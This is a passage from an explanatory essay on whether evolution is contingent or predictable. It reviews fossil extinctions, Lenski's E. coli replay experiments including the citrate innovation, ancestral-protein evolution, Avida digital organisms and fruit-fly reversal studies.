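Derek Turner's defence of Gould centres on the remaining assumption, that survival had nothing to do with an animal's traits. Beatty's *Replaying Life's Tape* had denied that Gould linked contingency with random processes such as genetic drift. Turner replied in 2011 that Gould did have a random process in mind, one that acts on whole species. Some lineages split into new species more often than others, or lose species less often, and biologists call this species sorting whatever its cause. The cause may be a useful trait, but if it is pure chance, sorting works like drift, with species in place of individuals. Gould had been interested in this possibility since at least 1973, when he and three colleagues published computer-generated family trees in which every lineage had the same chance of branching or dying out.

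Turner reads Gould's contingency as including both of Beatty's senses. Nobody could have predicted which species would survive the lottery, and everything that evolved later depended on which ones did. Turner concluded that the lottery was still a viable hypothesis and that scientists had largely failed to test it. Reclassifying *Opabinia* does not test whether species survived by chance, because they could have done so whether they belonged to 25 phyla or to ten. Measuring disparity does not test it either. Both help show only how much difference random survival would make.

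A direct test would compare the survivors of an extinction with the victims. Suppose 12 of the 25 lineages live in deep water. If habitat makes no difference, ten randomly drawn survivors would include 4.8 deep-water lineages on average, and eight or more only about 1.3 percent of the time. Eight deep-water survivors would therefore be good evidence of selectivity, but six would not be, because a random draw produces six or more about 28 percent of the time. With so few lineages, a moderate advantage is easy to miss, so failing to find selectivity is weak evidence for a lottery.

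Even if survival were selective, the survivors could still vary widely between reruns. Suppose each deep-water lineage has a 60 percent chance of surviving and each shallow-water lineage a 20 percent chance. About ten still survive, but two runs share only 4.8 survivors on average, compared with 4 in the fair draw. The kind of survivor is more repeatable, since on average nearly three-quarters come from deep water. Gould's prediction about particular lineages could therefore be nearly right even if survival depended strongly on habitat.

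The best Cambrian case is the Sinsk event, about 513.5 million years ago, which came after the animals of the Chinese site where *Myllokunmingia* lived and before those of the Burgess Shale. It killed about half of the known species, according to Science's *A motley crew of fossils illuminates an ancient, mysterious extinction event*. Murphy, Penny and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in metazoan functional diversity across the Cambrian Radiation*, studied animals with skeletons in Siberia from 529 to 508 million years ago and found limited evidence that the extinction was selective. The number of species recovered quickly, but the range of ways of life kept shrinking until about 508 million years ago. So even if survival was close to random, the extinction had lasting effects on how animals lived.

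Soft-bodied animals seem to have fared differently depending on where they lived. In January 2026 a Chinese team described the Huayuan biota, fossils from a site in Hunan province about 512 million years old. The team has classified 8,681 specimens into 153 species, 59 percent of them new, according to the Nanjing Institute of Geology and Palaeontology's *Huayuan Biota Decodes Earth's First Phanerozoic Mass Extinction* (2026). After comparing the site with others, the team concluded that deep water had been a refuge. Some of the species also occur in the Burgess Shale, on what is now another continent, so at least some animals had spread widely, which would have protected them against a local disaster.

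How deep an animal lives may have little to do with how well its body is designed. Gould allowed for extinctions of this sort, in which animals survive because of traits that had never mattered in the same way before. But such an extinction is more repeatable than a lottery if its cause is independent of the animals. Quanta Magazine's *A Treasure Trove of Cambrian Fossils Rewrites the Story of Early Life* (2026) attributes the Sinsk event to volcanic gas that drained oxygen from the oceans, most severely in shallow waters. If history were replayed from the start of the Cambrian, the same volcanoes would erupt, barring chance differences in the geology, and deep-water animals would again have better odds.

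A later disaster, the Late Ordovician extinction about 445 million years ago, seems to have helped the vertebrates directly. Hagiwara and Sallan (2026), in *Mass extinction triggered the early radiations of jawed vertebrates*, found that it removed many of their competitors, after which jawed vertebrates and their jawless relatives diversified in isolated refuges. Their later success depended on a particular extinction, which is contingency in the sense of causal dependence. Yet they diversified in parallel in separate places, and the recovery resembled those after other extinctions with similar climates, so parts of the process look repeatable.

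Following one group through several extinctions would be more informative than studying a single extinction, because a trait that helps in one may be useless in the next. Cole and Hopkins (2021) designed such a test for a group of crinoids (sea lilies), coding their bodies and ways of life separately to compare survival with each. To do the same for the soft-bodied animals of the Cambrian, researchers need rich sites from both before and after the Sinsk event. Until Huayuan was discovered, they had no top-quality site from just after it.

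## Replaying bacterial evolution in the laboratory

Fossils record only one run of the tape, and Gould wrote that "we can't possibly perform the experiment" of replaying it. Biologists can now do this on a small scale with bacteria, which go through several generations a day and survive freezing. A researcher can thaw an ancestor years later and let it evolve again.

Two experimental designs match Beatty's two senses of contingency. In a parallel replay, identical populations start together in identical conditions, and the differences that develop between them show how unpredictable evolution is. In an analytic replay, researchers take frozen cells from different points in one population's history and restart evolution from each. If an outcome occurs more often from later points than from earlier ones, it depended on something that happened in between.

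### Twelve flasks

The best-known parallel replay began in 1988, when the American biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, all descended from one cell. His paper *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli* describes the daily routine, in which someone moves a hundredth of each culture into a flask of fresh liquid and the bacteria multiply until they run out of glucose, the sugar they feed on. Growing back a hundredfold takes about 6.6 doublings, or generations, and leaves some 500 million cells in each flask. Every 500 generations, or about 75 days, the laboratory freezes a sample of each population.

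The populations began alike except for a harmless genetic marker that six of them carry, and the strain does not exchange DNA between cells. All later differences therefore come from new mutations and from selection and drift acting on them. Lenski planned to stop at 2,000 generations, but the laboratory froze the 80,000-generation samples on 7 August 2024 (Long-Term Evolution Experiment, *80,000 Generations*, 2024). In September 2025 the experiment returned from Texas to Michigan State University and resumed at 82,000 generations (Barrick, *Return of the coli*, 2025).

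The twelve populations evolved in many of the same ways. Researchers measure fitness by having evolved bacteria compete with their thawed ancestor, and all twelve populations became much fitter, quickly at first and then more slowly. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, reports that all twelve also grow faster on glucose, start growing sooner after each transfer and have larger cells. All of them lost the ability to feed on another sugar, ribose, through similar deletions of DNA. At least three genes had mutated in every population, although most of the genes examined had not mutated in any. If the mutations had spread by luck alone, they would not have been found in the same few genes in all twelve populations.

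Even when the same gene mutated in different populations, the position and type of the mutation almost always varied. By 2008 four populations had developed faults in DNA repair that raised their mutation rates. Before generation 6,000, one population had split into two types that continued to coexist. One type grows faster on glucose, and the other survives better after the glucose runs out, apparently by feeding on what dead cells release.

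The populations also differed greatly in fitness on sugars they had not evolved with. After 2,000 generations, the variation between populations in how much their fitness had changed was about a hundred times greater on maltose and lactose than on glucose. The populations had climbed peaks of similar height on the adaptive landscape of their own environment, but those peaks had very different heights in other environments. A difference between populations that hardly mattered on one food could therefore determine which of them survived on another.

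The same pattern appears in experiments other than Lenski's. Blount and colleagues reviewed 51 replay studies in 2018 and concluded that replicate populations often evolve similarly to some degree, with the greatest similarity in overall fitness, less in the traits behind it and the least in genetic changes. Populations with similar fitness in the environment where they evolved commonly perform differently in other environments.

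### The population that learned to eat citrate

The liquid in the flasks also contains citrate, which helps the cells take up iron. There are about twelve molecules of it for every molecule of glucose. The large amount is a historical accident, dating from the 1940s, when the microbiologist Bernard Davis added citrate to the recipe to make penicillin kill bacteria more efficiently. *E. coli* normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present, because it cannot bring it into the cell. Any cell that could feed on it would have a large food supply to itself.

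In January 2003 a researcher noticed that one flask was much cloudier than the others. Contamination had caused every earlier case, so the laboratory threw the culture away and restarted the population from its sample at generation 33,000. In April the restarted flask turned cloudy too. Tests showed that the cells were *E. coli* with mutations found only in that population. They were feeding on citrate, so the restart had unintentionally been the laboratory's first replay of the event.

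Blount, then a doctoral student of Lenski's, searched the frozen samples to find when the trait arose. He found no citrate users at generation 31,000, but they made up about 0.5 percent of the population at 31,500 and 19 percent at 32,500. They had fallen to about 1 percent at 33,000, but took over soon after. The early citrate users grew so poorly on citrate that competitors that had become better at using glucose probably almost wiped them out.

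The ability to use citrate in the presence of oxygen began with a mutation that duplicated a stretch of DNA. The second copy of the gene for a citrate transporter, a protein that carries citrate into the cell, landed beside a genetic switch that is active when oxygen is present. Further copies of the same stretch then strengthened the ability.

It is harder to explain why only one population evolved this trait, and why it took more than 30,000 generations. The *E. coli* genome has about 4.6 million positions, and each population had gone through billions of mutations, so every simple mutation had probably occurred many times in each. The trait might require one extremely rare mutation, which happened to occur in only one population. Or it might require a more ordinary mutation that works, or occurs at a reasonable rate, only in cells that already carry certain other mutations. An earlier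 mutation that makes a later innovation possible or more likely is called a potentiating mutation.

An analytic replay can tell these explanations apart. If the trait merely needed one very rare mutation, cells from every generation should be equally likely to produce it. If it needed a history of potentiating mutations, cells frozen after those mutations should produce it more often. Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski published three such experiments in 2008. In one, they let 72 populations evolve for about 3,700 generations under the usual daily routine. In the other two, they spread large numbers of cells on plates with citrate as the food and waited 59 days in one experiment and 45 in the other.

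| Starting generation | Daily routine, 72 populations | Plates for 59 days, 340 plates | Plates for 45 days, 2,800 cultures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15,000 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 800 |
| 20,000 to 30,000 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 150 | 4 of 1,200 |
| 30,500 to 32,500 | 4 of 30 | 5 of 150 | 4 of 800 |

The trait evolved again 17 times, never from cells of the first 15,000 generations. The largest experiment is the weakest evidence on its own. If all 2,800 cultures had been equally likely to produce the trait, there would have been about a 7 percent chance that none of the eight successes came from the 800 early cultures. But the results of all three experiments are consistent, and the researchers estimate that the combined probability of such a pattern would be less than 1 in 10,000 if the rare-mutation explanation were true.

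The successes begin at generation 20,000 because at least one potentiating mutation had arisen by then, raising the rate at which cells acquired the ability to use citrate from undetectable to very low. Blount found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, which implies a rate below roughly one in 2.8 trillion under those conditions. He sequenced the DNA of 29 clones and found that three lineages had coexisted in the flask for more than 10,000 generations before the trait appeared. All three included cells that could evolve it, but some lineages evolved it more readily than others, so more than one potentiating mutation was probably involved.

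Even after potentiation, the trait evolved in only four of the 30 populations restarted from generation 30,500 or later under the daily routine. In Beatty's terms, the earlier mutations were nearly necessary under these conditions but far from sufficient.

### Did the trait need 20,000 generations?

After a mutation occurs, it must still spread through the population. In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) put the first citrate mutation into strains from many points in the population's history and measured its effect on fitness. The mutation was slightly beneficial in the original ancestor, harmful in some later strains, and beneficial again by the time the trait evolved. Its early advantage was too small for it to spread, because other mutations then offered much larger gains on glucose. A citrate user had a better chance once those gains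 had mostly run out.

Other evidence suggests that the trait would not have survived on its own. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* (2015) describes an earlier mutation in *gltA*, a gene for an enzyme in central metabolism, that helped cells grow on acetate and helped save the weak citrate trait from extinction when it first appeared. Two further mutations, the duplication and a change to a second transporter, are enough for full citrate use, but cells without the right history apparently could not evolve it in those two steps.

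Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, disputed that so much history was needed. They grew several strains on citrate alone or on citrate with a little glucose or glycerol, and moved the cells in the mixed cultures to fresh liquid once a week instead of once a day. They isolated 46 independent citrate users, some after as few as 12 generations, with the same kind of mutations as in Lenski's flask. Even the ancestor of Lenski's populations acquired the trait after nine weeks, or little more than 50 generations. Van Hofwegen and colleagues concluded that the trait's rarity in the long-term experiment was an artefact of the conditions.

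Roth and Maisnier-Patin, in *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, suggested that the cause was interrupted selection. The ability to use citrate is most valuable when glucose has run out. In Lenski's routine, cells are without glucose for only part of each day before the next transfer brings more. With weekly transfers, they are without it for days.

This objection undermines any claim that *E. coli* needs tens of thousands of generations to evolve the trait, but it does not remove the effect of history within the long-term experiment. Van Hofwegen and colleagues did not compare early with late cells from Lenski's populations, so their results cannot show whether late cells were better prepared. Blount made that comparison on plates where citrate was the food for weeks, and only later cells evolved the trait. The ancestor could already give rise to the trait, but how easily a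 lineage did so depended on its earlier mutations and on how often it received fresh glucose.

Taylor's *Similar Data, Different Conclusions* reported the dispute as more about semantics than science. That is partly right, since a trait can be easy to evolve under one regime and contingent under another. But changing the schedule, which nobody had tried in the original flasks, showed that the long delay depended on the daily routine. Replays that kept that routine fixed could not have revealed this.

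### When the less fit clone wins

Another replay from the same experiment shows how an early advantage can turn into a handicap. In *Second-Order Selection for Evolvability in a Large Escherichia coli Population*, Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011) thawed cells from generation 500 of one population and picked two clones with mutations that later took over the population and two from lineages that later died out. The eventual winners were 6.3 percent less fit than the eventual losers. If that gap had stayed constant, the winners would have gone extinct within about another 350 generations.

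To test whether the winners had simply been lucky, the researchers started ten populations from each of the four clones and let all forty evolve for 883 generations, about as long as the two types had coexisted in the original flask. Descendants of the winners ended up 2.1 percent fitter on average than descendants of the losers. The comeback was therefore the more likely result, although not every descendant of a winner was fitter than every descendant of a loser.

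Part of the explanation is epistasis. The two types had different mutations in *topA*, a gene that affects how tightly DNA coils. A later mutation in another gene, *spoT*, raises fitness by about 9 percent both in the ancestor and alongside the winners' version of *topA*, but has almost no effect alongside the losers' version. *spoT* mutations appeared in 6 of the 20 clones descended from winners and in none of the 20 descended from losers. The losers had gained fitness faster early on, but through mutations that left them unable to benefit much from one of the best later ones.

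Forty reruns show that the winning clones' success was not especially lucky, although someone who saw only the original flask at generation 500 would have predicted that other clones would win. The reruns also show how contingency can make evolution more predictable, because once a lineage has the winners' version of *topA*, its later success becomes more likely.

*Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* (2024) also reports contingency alongside convergence. It counts a mutation as contingent if its benefit depends significantly on earlier beneficial mutations, and it finds that such contingency is frequent even though outcomes are highly similar across populations. An outcome can depend on an earlier step and still happen nearly every time if the earlier step does too.

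### Two yeasts in the same conditions

Lenski's populations all began from the same clone. N'Guessan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts*, instead compared how distantly related species evolve in the same conditions. They evolved fission yeast for 10,000 generations in the conditions that an earlier team had used for budding yeast, the species bakers and brewers use. The two species share about 4,500 of their roughly 6,000 genes, but they have evolved separately for a very long time. Ten of the fifteen fission yeast populations reached the end, and the other five were lost to contamination or pipetting errors.

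All ten populations became fitter, often through similar changes. Nineteen genes acquired lasting mutations in at least two populations, and most of these genes help cells cope with low oxygen. Oxygen was scarce in the unshaken, covered wells. The most common adaptation changed how cells process carbon, making them less dependent on oxygen. Wild fission yeasts have evolved similar changes.

In budding yeast, different genes mutated repeatedly, mainly those affecting mating, a signalling pathway that controls growth, and the production of adenine, one of the building blocks of DNA. In fission yeast, the repeated changes were easier to see in gene activity than in mutations. Evolution was therefore fairly repeatable within each species, but the genes involved differed between species. By the measures of contingency used earlier, much of the genetic difference came from the populations' different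 starting points.

The comparison is limited because budding yeast began much fitter in these conditions and is better at living without oxygen, so the same wells may have posed a different problem for each species. Because the experiment included only two species, it cannot show which of their many differences made them evolve differently. Yeast and bacteria also do not share every large pattern. Half of Lenski's populations eventually evolved high mutation rates, but budding yeast populations have not done so in standard laboratory conditions.

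### What twelve flasks can show about the history of life

Conway Morris regards bacterial populations with a frozen fossil record as the best available approximation to rerunning the tape, but they cover a narrow range of conditions. Lenski's twelve populations live on one main food in a nearly constant environment, with no predators or other species. Populations with identical ancestors and one obvious way to feed are likely to evolve alike, so evolution is probably less repeatable in more varied environments than the agreement among the twelve suggests.

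Lenski's experiment may also make citrate use look more contingent than it is in nature. Researchers have isolated *E. coli* that use citrate in the presence of oxygen from pigs, cattle, horses and pigeons. Those strains appear to have picked up a working transporter gene from other species on small loops of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Bacteria on a farm therefore have a shortcut to the trait that is unavailable to Lenski's populations. The outcome is less contingent still if the question is whether any bacteria use citrate, rather than whether *E. coli* does. Many other bacteria already live on citrate, and they would still consume it in a replay where *E. coli* never evolved the ability.

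With only twelve populations, one success is compatible with a probability anywhere from about 0.2 to 38 percent that a population would have evolved the trait by now. Any of the other eleven might still evolve it. Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations* (2024) notes that past contamination had left the citrate population 2,500 generations behind most of the others in 2024.

Laboratory control is imperfect. After the citrate users took over, a minority of cells without the trait lived alongside them for more than 10,000 generations and then died out. Lenski's laboratory restarted twenty populations from each of two earlier points, and the minority survived in all forty. The probability of extinction through ordinary luck was therefore probably below about 7 percent. Lenski suspects an accidental disturbance, such as impure water, a mistake in preparing the growth medium or soap left in a flask.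 Palaeontologists who study the Sinsk event cannot run such replays to help separate luck from an outside shock.

The experiment also cannot test Gould's lottery, because all twelve populations belong to one species. Its strongest result is evidence against a narrower claim, that selection will always find a good solution if one exists. None of the populations used an abundant food in their flasks for more than 30,000 generations, and eleven were still not using it at 80,000. Using it required the right mutations in the right order, and selection could not make them occur.

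## How far back history still matters: proteins and digital organisms

Lenski's twelve populations show how far chance can drive identical populations apart, but not how much their starting point matters. To measure both, researchers need several starting points and several runs from each. Blount and colleagues call this a historical difference experiment, and 14 of the 51 studies in their survey used some version of it. Populations first evolve separately and accumulate different mutations. Researchers then move them all to the same new environment and see whether they end up alike.

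With only one run from each start, researchers could not tell whether different endpoints were due to the different starts or whether runs from the same start would have differed just as much.

### Separating selection, luck and history

In 1995 Michael Travisano, Lenski and colleagues published the first experiment of this kind to quantify the effect of history. They took one clone from each of the twelve *E. coli* populations after 2,000 generations on glucose, founded three new populations from each clone, and let all 36 evolve for 1,000 generations on maltose, one of the sugars on which the clones had diverged widely.

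The design separates the effects of selection, luck and history. Selection changes the average of all the populations. Luck appears as the spread among populations founded by the same clone, since they share both genes and conditions, and history as the spread between groups founded by different clones. The invented figures below show the calculation for three clones.

| Clone | Fitness on maltose at the start | Fitness of its three populations at the end | Average at the end |
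|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.70 | 1.17, 1.20, 1.23 | 1.20 |
| Y | 0.90 | 1.22, 1.25, 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Z | 1.10 | 1.27, 1.30, 1.33 | 1.30 |

Average fitness rises from 0.90 to 1.25, so selection contributes 0.35. Luck contributes a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of 0.03 within each group of three. The variance (the standard deviation squared) between the three final averages is 0.0025. Luck alone would give those averages a variance of 0.03² ÷ 3, or 0.0003. That leaves 0.0022 for history, a standard deviation of about 0.047. The clones began with a standard deviation of 0.20, so about three-quarters of the historical difference has disappeared. In Beatty's terms, the spread within groups measures unpredictability and the spread between groups measures causal dependence.

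The real populations behaved much like this. Selection over 1,000 generations largely erased the differences in fitness on maltose that had built up over the previous 2,000. Other teams have since used the design on organisms ranging from brewer's yeast to a bacterium that causes disease in people. Bundy, Ofria and Lenski (2021) write in *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms* that selection usually dominates traits closely tied to fitness, while luck and history matter more for traits under weak selection.

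Early studies suggested that selection could not always erase the effects of the past. Blount and colleagues cite one in which two closely related virus strains differed in their capacity to adapt further, and another in which *E. coli* from different host animals adapted to the same glucose medium at different rates. Travisano's team suspected that 2,000 generations was too short, and wrote that over much longer periods the mark of history might become "too deep to be obscured even by intense selection".

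### Restarting evolution from ancient proteins

Xie, Pu and colleagues (2021), in *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*, restarted evolution from extinct proteins, which nobody can do with an extinct animal. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and researchers can infer the probable sequence of an ancestral protein by comparing its descendants in living species. They can then build a gene for the ancestral protein and test what it does.

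The team chose the BCL-2 family, proteins that help control whether a cell destroys itself. They work by binding to other proteins, including BID and NOXA. The human protein MCL-1 binds both strongly, while human BCL-2 binds BID but not NOXA. The two belong to branches of the family that split before the last common ancestor of all animals, and only about 20 percent of their sequences still match. Tests on the reconstructed proteins indicated that their common ancestor bound both partners and that the BCL-2 branch later lost its ability to bind NOXA. Because some positions in the ancient sequences are uncertain, the team also built versions with the plausible alternatives. These mostly behaved the same way, but they left some doubt about exactly when the loss happened.

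The researchers then evolved six proteins, four reconstructed and two human. Three bound both BID and NOXA, and the team selected them to stop binding NOXA. The other three bound only BID, and the team selected them to bind NOXA as well. Each protein's gene sat in a virus that infects bacteria, and the virus could make infectious offspring only if the protein bound the right partners. The team did four runs from each protein, each lasting four days, or about 100 rounds of viral replication.

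All 24 runs reached the target, but the proteins changed in very different ways. One hundred new amino acids, at 75 positions, rose above a frequency of 5 percent in at least one run. Of these, 73 appeared in just one run, and only four arose from more than one starting protein. On average, two runs from the same protein differed in 78 percent of the amino acids they had acquired, and two runs from different proteins differed in 92 percent.

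Luck therefore accounts for much of the disagreement, and history seems to add little when judged by the gap between 78 and 92 percent. History has a larger effect on the team's other measure, the probability that two randomly drawn copies of the gene differ at a site that varies. This probability was on average 30 percent higher across separate runs from one protein than within a single run. Pooling runs from different proteins raised it by a further 80 percent.

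The effect of history also grew steadily with the evolutionary distance between the starting proteins, while the effect of luck stayed about the same. For proteins as far apart as human MCL-1 and human BCL-2, history roughly doubled the variation, an effect three times that of luck. Among proteins selected to stop binding NOXA, the most distant pair acquired 34 new amino acids between them, and only three appeared in runs from both. Among those selected to start binding it, the most distant pair shared one of 40 new amino acids.

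These counts include every change that became common, whether or not it helped, so some of the 73 may have spread alongside useful changes without contributing anything themselves. The only change that appeared in every run under any one kind of selection was a mutation that cut the protein short, and it had no detectable effect on binding. The experiment's large virus populations, high mutation rate and strong selection on a single gene favour repeatable results, so luck was probably more important in the real history of these proteins. But in animal cells the proteins have many other partners, which could make their evolution more repeatable by ruling out some of the solutions that worked in the experiment.

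### How epistasis accumulates

Epistasis explains why the starting protein mattered. Xie and colleagues showed this by taking the mutations that had changed one protein's binding and putting them into another protein that had been through the same kind of selection. Eleven of the 12 transfers failed. The one that worked was between the two most similar proteins, and the reverse transfer failed.

Some mutations that worked in an ancient protein ruined binding in its descendants, so a change in between had made them unusable. Others worked in a later protein but not in its ancestors, so a change in between had made them usable, much like the potentiating mutations in Lenski's citrate population. Both kinds of change had occurred on almost every branch of the family tree, including branches where the protein's binding stayed the same. Two proteins can therefore do the same job for hundreds of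 millions of years while the mutations that could give each a new job become steadily more different.

A simple calculation shows how changes in a protein's sequence can gradually make the effects of later mutations harder to predict. Suppose each change has a 1 percent chance of spoiling a particular later mutation. The chance that the mutation would still work is about 61 percent after 50 changes and about 13 percent after 200. A forecast based on a close relative is therefore fairly good, but forecasts become nearly worthless as the relative grows more distant. This is a simplification, because it ignores changes that allow new mutations to work or restore ones that had been spoiled.

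Luck, by contrast, mattered because several sets of mutations could do the same job. In all four runs from human MCL-1, the same mutation became common and was largely responsible for the loss of NOXA binding, but it worked only alongside other mutations, which differed from run to run. Fewer routes were open to human BCL-2. When the team selected it only to keep binding BID, a few viruses gained NOXA binding by accident, and 11 of the 12 sequenced carried the same mutation. A protein's evolution is partly predictable because the routes open to it are limited, but the limits differ from one protein to another.

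Studies of other molecules support the same conclusion. Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, describe the receptor for the hormone cortisol, which could tolerate a mutation needed for high specificity only after another mutation had occurred. They also review a study that measured the fitness of more than 260,000 variants of one bacterial enzyme. The fitness landscape had many local peaks, but many uphill routes led to the highest one. Li and colleagues conclude that ruggedness may do less to trap populations than to make it hard to predict which peak each will reach.

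Evolutionary history can also affect outcomes without making them predictable. In *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*, Smith, Smith and colleagues found that both distant and recent history affected the fitness of evolving bacterial populations, but only recent history produced predictable patterns. A biologist who knows that two strains separated long ago might therefore expect them to evolve differently without being able to say how.

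### Digital organisms and perfect records

Six proteins with four runs each is a small sample, and the ancestral sequences are inferences. Computer experiments remove both limits. In Avida, the evolving organisms are small computer programs. *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015) explains that each has a genome made from 26 possible instructions, including those it needs to copy itself. The copies inherit their parent's genome with occasional errors, and the programs compete for memory and processing time. Researchers usually add rewards for performing logical operations on numbers, so programs that evolve these abilities reproduce faster.

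Digital organisms copy themselves, mutate and compete, so this is real evolution by natural selection, not just a model of it, though it lacks most of the chemistry and development that shape living things. Its great advantage is that researchers can save every genome and trace the full line of descent, whereas Lenski's laboratory has only periodic frozen samples. Researchers can also repeat a run exactly with the same random numbers, or restart it with new ones to see what else might have happened.

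In *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, an early use of Avida for this purpose, Wagenaar and Adami (2004) moved adapted populations to new environments. The populations adapted quickly, but their history still significantly affected their fitness. History had a larger effect when the new environment resembled the old one, and selection was more dominant when the two differed.

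Bundy and colleagues tested Travisano's suspicion by varying how long the first phase lasted. They evolved ten populations from one ancestor for 500,000 updates, Avida's unit of time, which came to about 66,000 generations. The environment rewarded 38 logical operations. From each population they took the most common genome after 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 updates, representing shallow, intermediate and deep history. Each of these 30 genomes founded ten populations in each of two new environments, and the resulting 600 populations evolved for 100,000 updates. One environment rewarded the 38 old operations and 38 new ones, and the other rewarded only the new ones.

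In the environment that kept the old rewards, selection contributed several times as much to fitness as history did when the history was shallow, but history contributed at least as much as selection when it was deep. In the environment with only new rewards, history's share also grew with depth, but selection still contributed more even when the first phase had lasted five times as long as the second. Selection's contribution exceeded that of even the deepest history within a few thousand updates. Genome length was under little selection, so the founders' differences in length persisted, and these were larger when the history was deeper.

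The results confirm that history can become too deep for selection to erase within a given time, partly because the ten original populations had reached very different levels of fitness. In the environment that kept the old rewards, they carried those gains with them, and founders with a long history also had less left to gain. The lasting differences there are largely inherited advantages, and they need not mean that the weaker lineages had lost the ability to catch up. In the environment with only new rewards, the old abilities were worth little and most founders had to start over. In a doctoral dissertation, Bundy (2021) reports that the depth of history also influenced whether adaptations to the old and new environments helped or hindered one another.

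*Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) took the question back to the start of life by examining all 914 programs of eight instructions that can copy themselves. In tests of which program would become the ancestor of all later life, one of the three fittest won more than half the time. If every program had an equal chance, one of those three would win about once in 300 runs. Luck still affected which program won, and the winner mattered for what came next because the programs differed widely in how much they could improve.

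### Finding the moment when the odds changed

With complete records, researchers can also ask when an outcome became likely. Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) did this outside Avida in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, using a system that evolves programs to solve a given problem. Each program had to classify a number as small, large or neither. Of 1,000 populations, only three produced a perfect solution within 200 generations, and 529 got stuck at a score of 75 percent. The researchers restarted each of the three successful populations 100 times from every generation before its solution appeared.

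In the first population, the chance of success jumped from 1 to 40 percent at generation 39. The best score in the population did not change, so tracking scores alone would have missed this turning point. Success was practically certain by generation 57, and the solution appeared 18 generations later. In the second population, the chance rose from 5 to 62 percent at generation 93, when the best score rose from 75 to 76 percent. In the third, the chance fell substantially and rose only at the very end.

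Because the researchers chose populations that had succeeded, the estimated chance was bound to end near 100 percent. The reruns show when it rose and how suddenly, but they do not by themselves identify the cause. In the first population, the main line of descent had no mutation at the turning point, so the cause may lie in the rest of the population. Ferguson and Lalejini also describe an Avida study that did isolate a cause, a single harmful mutation that raised the chance of evolving a simple form of learning by 64 percentage points. It occurred 26 steps of descent before the mutation that produced the learning. Nobody yet knows whether such findings from one population carry over to others.

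### When selection reverses the past

Experiments with fruit flies seem to point the other way. In *Beyond fixation*, Arnold, Greenspan and colleagues (2026) studied two sets of populations descended from the same stock. One set had bred on a 10-day cycle for hundreds of generations, up to about 1,200, and its flies developed fast and died young. The other set bred on a 28-day cycle. They switched ten populations from each cycle to the other and followed them.

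After about 51 generations on the slow cycle, or 143 on the fast one, the flies' death rates at each age matched those of populations that had long lived on that cycle. Their DNA converged on that of the long-established populations too. At about 600,000 of the 1.4 million variable sites the team tracked, the frequencies of gene versions changed differently in the two sets of flies, mostly in opposite directions. By the end, no site differed significantly between the switched and long-established populations. The test counted only frequency differences of at least 0.3, so smaller traces of history could remain. The researchers also think that the flies moved to the slow cycle may still be adapting.

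The reversal was possible because the early-breeding flies had kept most of the variation they needed. At about 38,000 of the sites that responded, ordinary sequencing had found only one version in all ten early-breeding populations. At every one of these sites, the missing version reappeared in at least six of the ten switched populations, and at about 72 percent of them it reappeared in all ten. New mutations could not have restored so many versions in populations of about 1,500 flies. Deeper sequencing of one population confirmed that many rare versions had been there all along. Arnold and colleagues suggest that selection preserved them because versions that help at one stage of life do harm at another, though they treat this as a working hypothesis.

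Losing a single gene can limit how bacteria later adapt. In *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment*, Patton, Meraz and colleagues (2025) deleted a gene that *E. coli* needs to make the hairs that help it form a film at the surface of a liquid. They evolved 24 populations, half with the gene and half without, in either test tubes or well-mixed flasks for 215 generations. The deletion was an advantage at first, because making the hairs uses resources. In tubes, however, bacteria with the gene evolved to colonise the surface as well as the liquid below, and they became much fitter. The fitness of tube populations without the gene rose by only about 4 percent on average, against 29 to 40 percent in the other three groups. *E. coli* has eleven other sets of genes for similar hairs, normally switched off, and none of the populations switched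 one on. In flasks, where a surface film is no help, bacteria with and without the gene both adapted well and acquired mutations in similar genes. The researchers deliberately removed a gene they expected to matter, and 215 generations is a short time, so the experiment does not show how common or lasting such limits are.

Part of the contrast with the flies comes from standing variation, the different gene versions already present in a population. Selection on the flies had only to make rare versions common again, and sexual reproduction could combine them. Each bacterial population and each viral run began from a single genotype, so it could adapt only through new mutations, whose effects depended on the genes already there. Standing variation does not always make evolution more repeatable, though. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which populations of a fluorescent protein first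 accumulated mutations with no visible effect. When the researchers then selected for a new colour, these populations adapted faster than those without hidden variation. But they took more varied routes because each had accumulated different mutations, whereas the ten fly populations had much the same variation.

Time since divergence matters because it gives mutations more chances to open or close evolutionary routes and populations more chances to lose gene versions for good. The flies had been apart for about a thousand generations, and the proteins for up to a billion years. But time is only a rough guide, since the bacteria in the tubes differed from their rivals at the start by one engineered deletion.

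The rest of the contrast comes from the level at which each study measured convergence. Travisano's team compared fitness and found convergence, while Xie's compared amino acids and found almost none, although all of Xie's runs achieved the same binding. The flies are unusual because even their DNA converged. History can also affect which functions evolve. Xie and colleagues also selected for a protein that binds NOXA but not BID, a combination that never evolved in nature. Human MCL-1, which binds both, evolved this specificity readily. Two descendants of human BCL-2, which had already evolved in the laboratory to bind both partners as MCL-1 does, died out under the same selection. Two failures are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that proteins with the same function can differ in what they can evolve to do.

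## Convergent evolution and Conway Morris's case for predictability

Many unrelated lineages have faced similar conditions, often for millions of years, and Conway Morris treats these cases as natural replays of evolution. He argues that if lineages with different pasts keep evolving the same designs, the details of those pasts cannot matter much.

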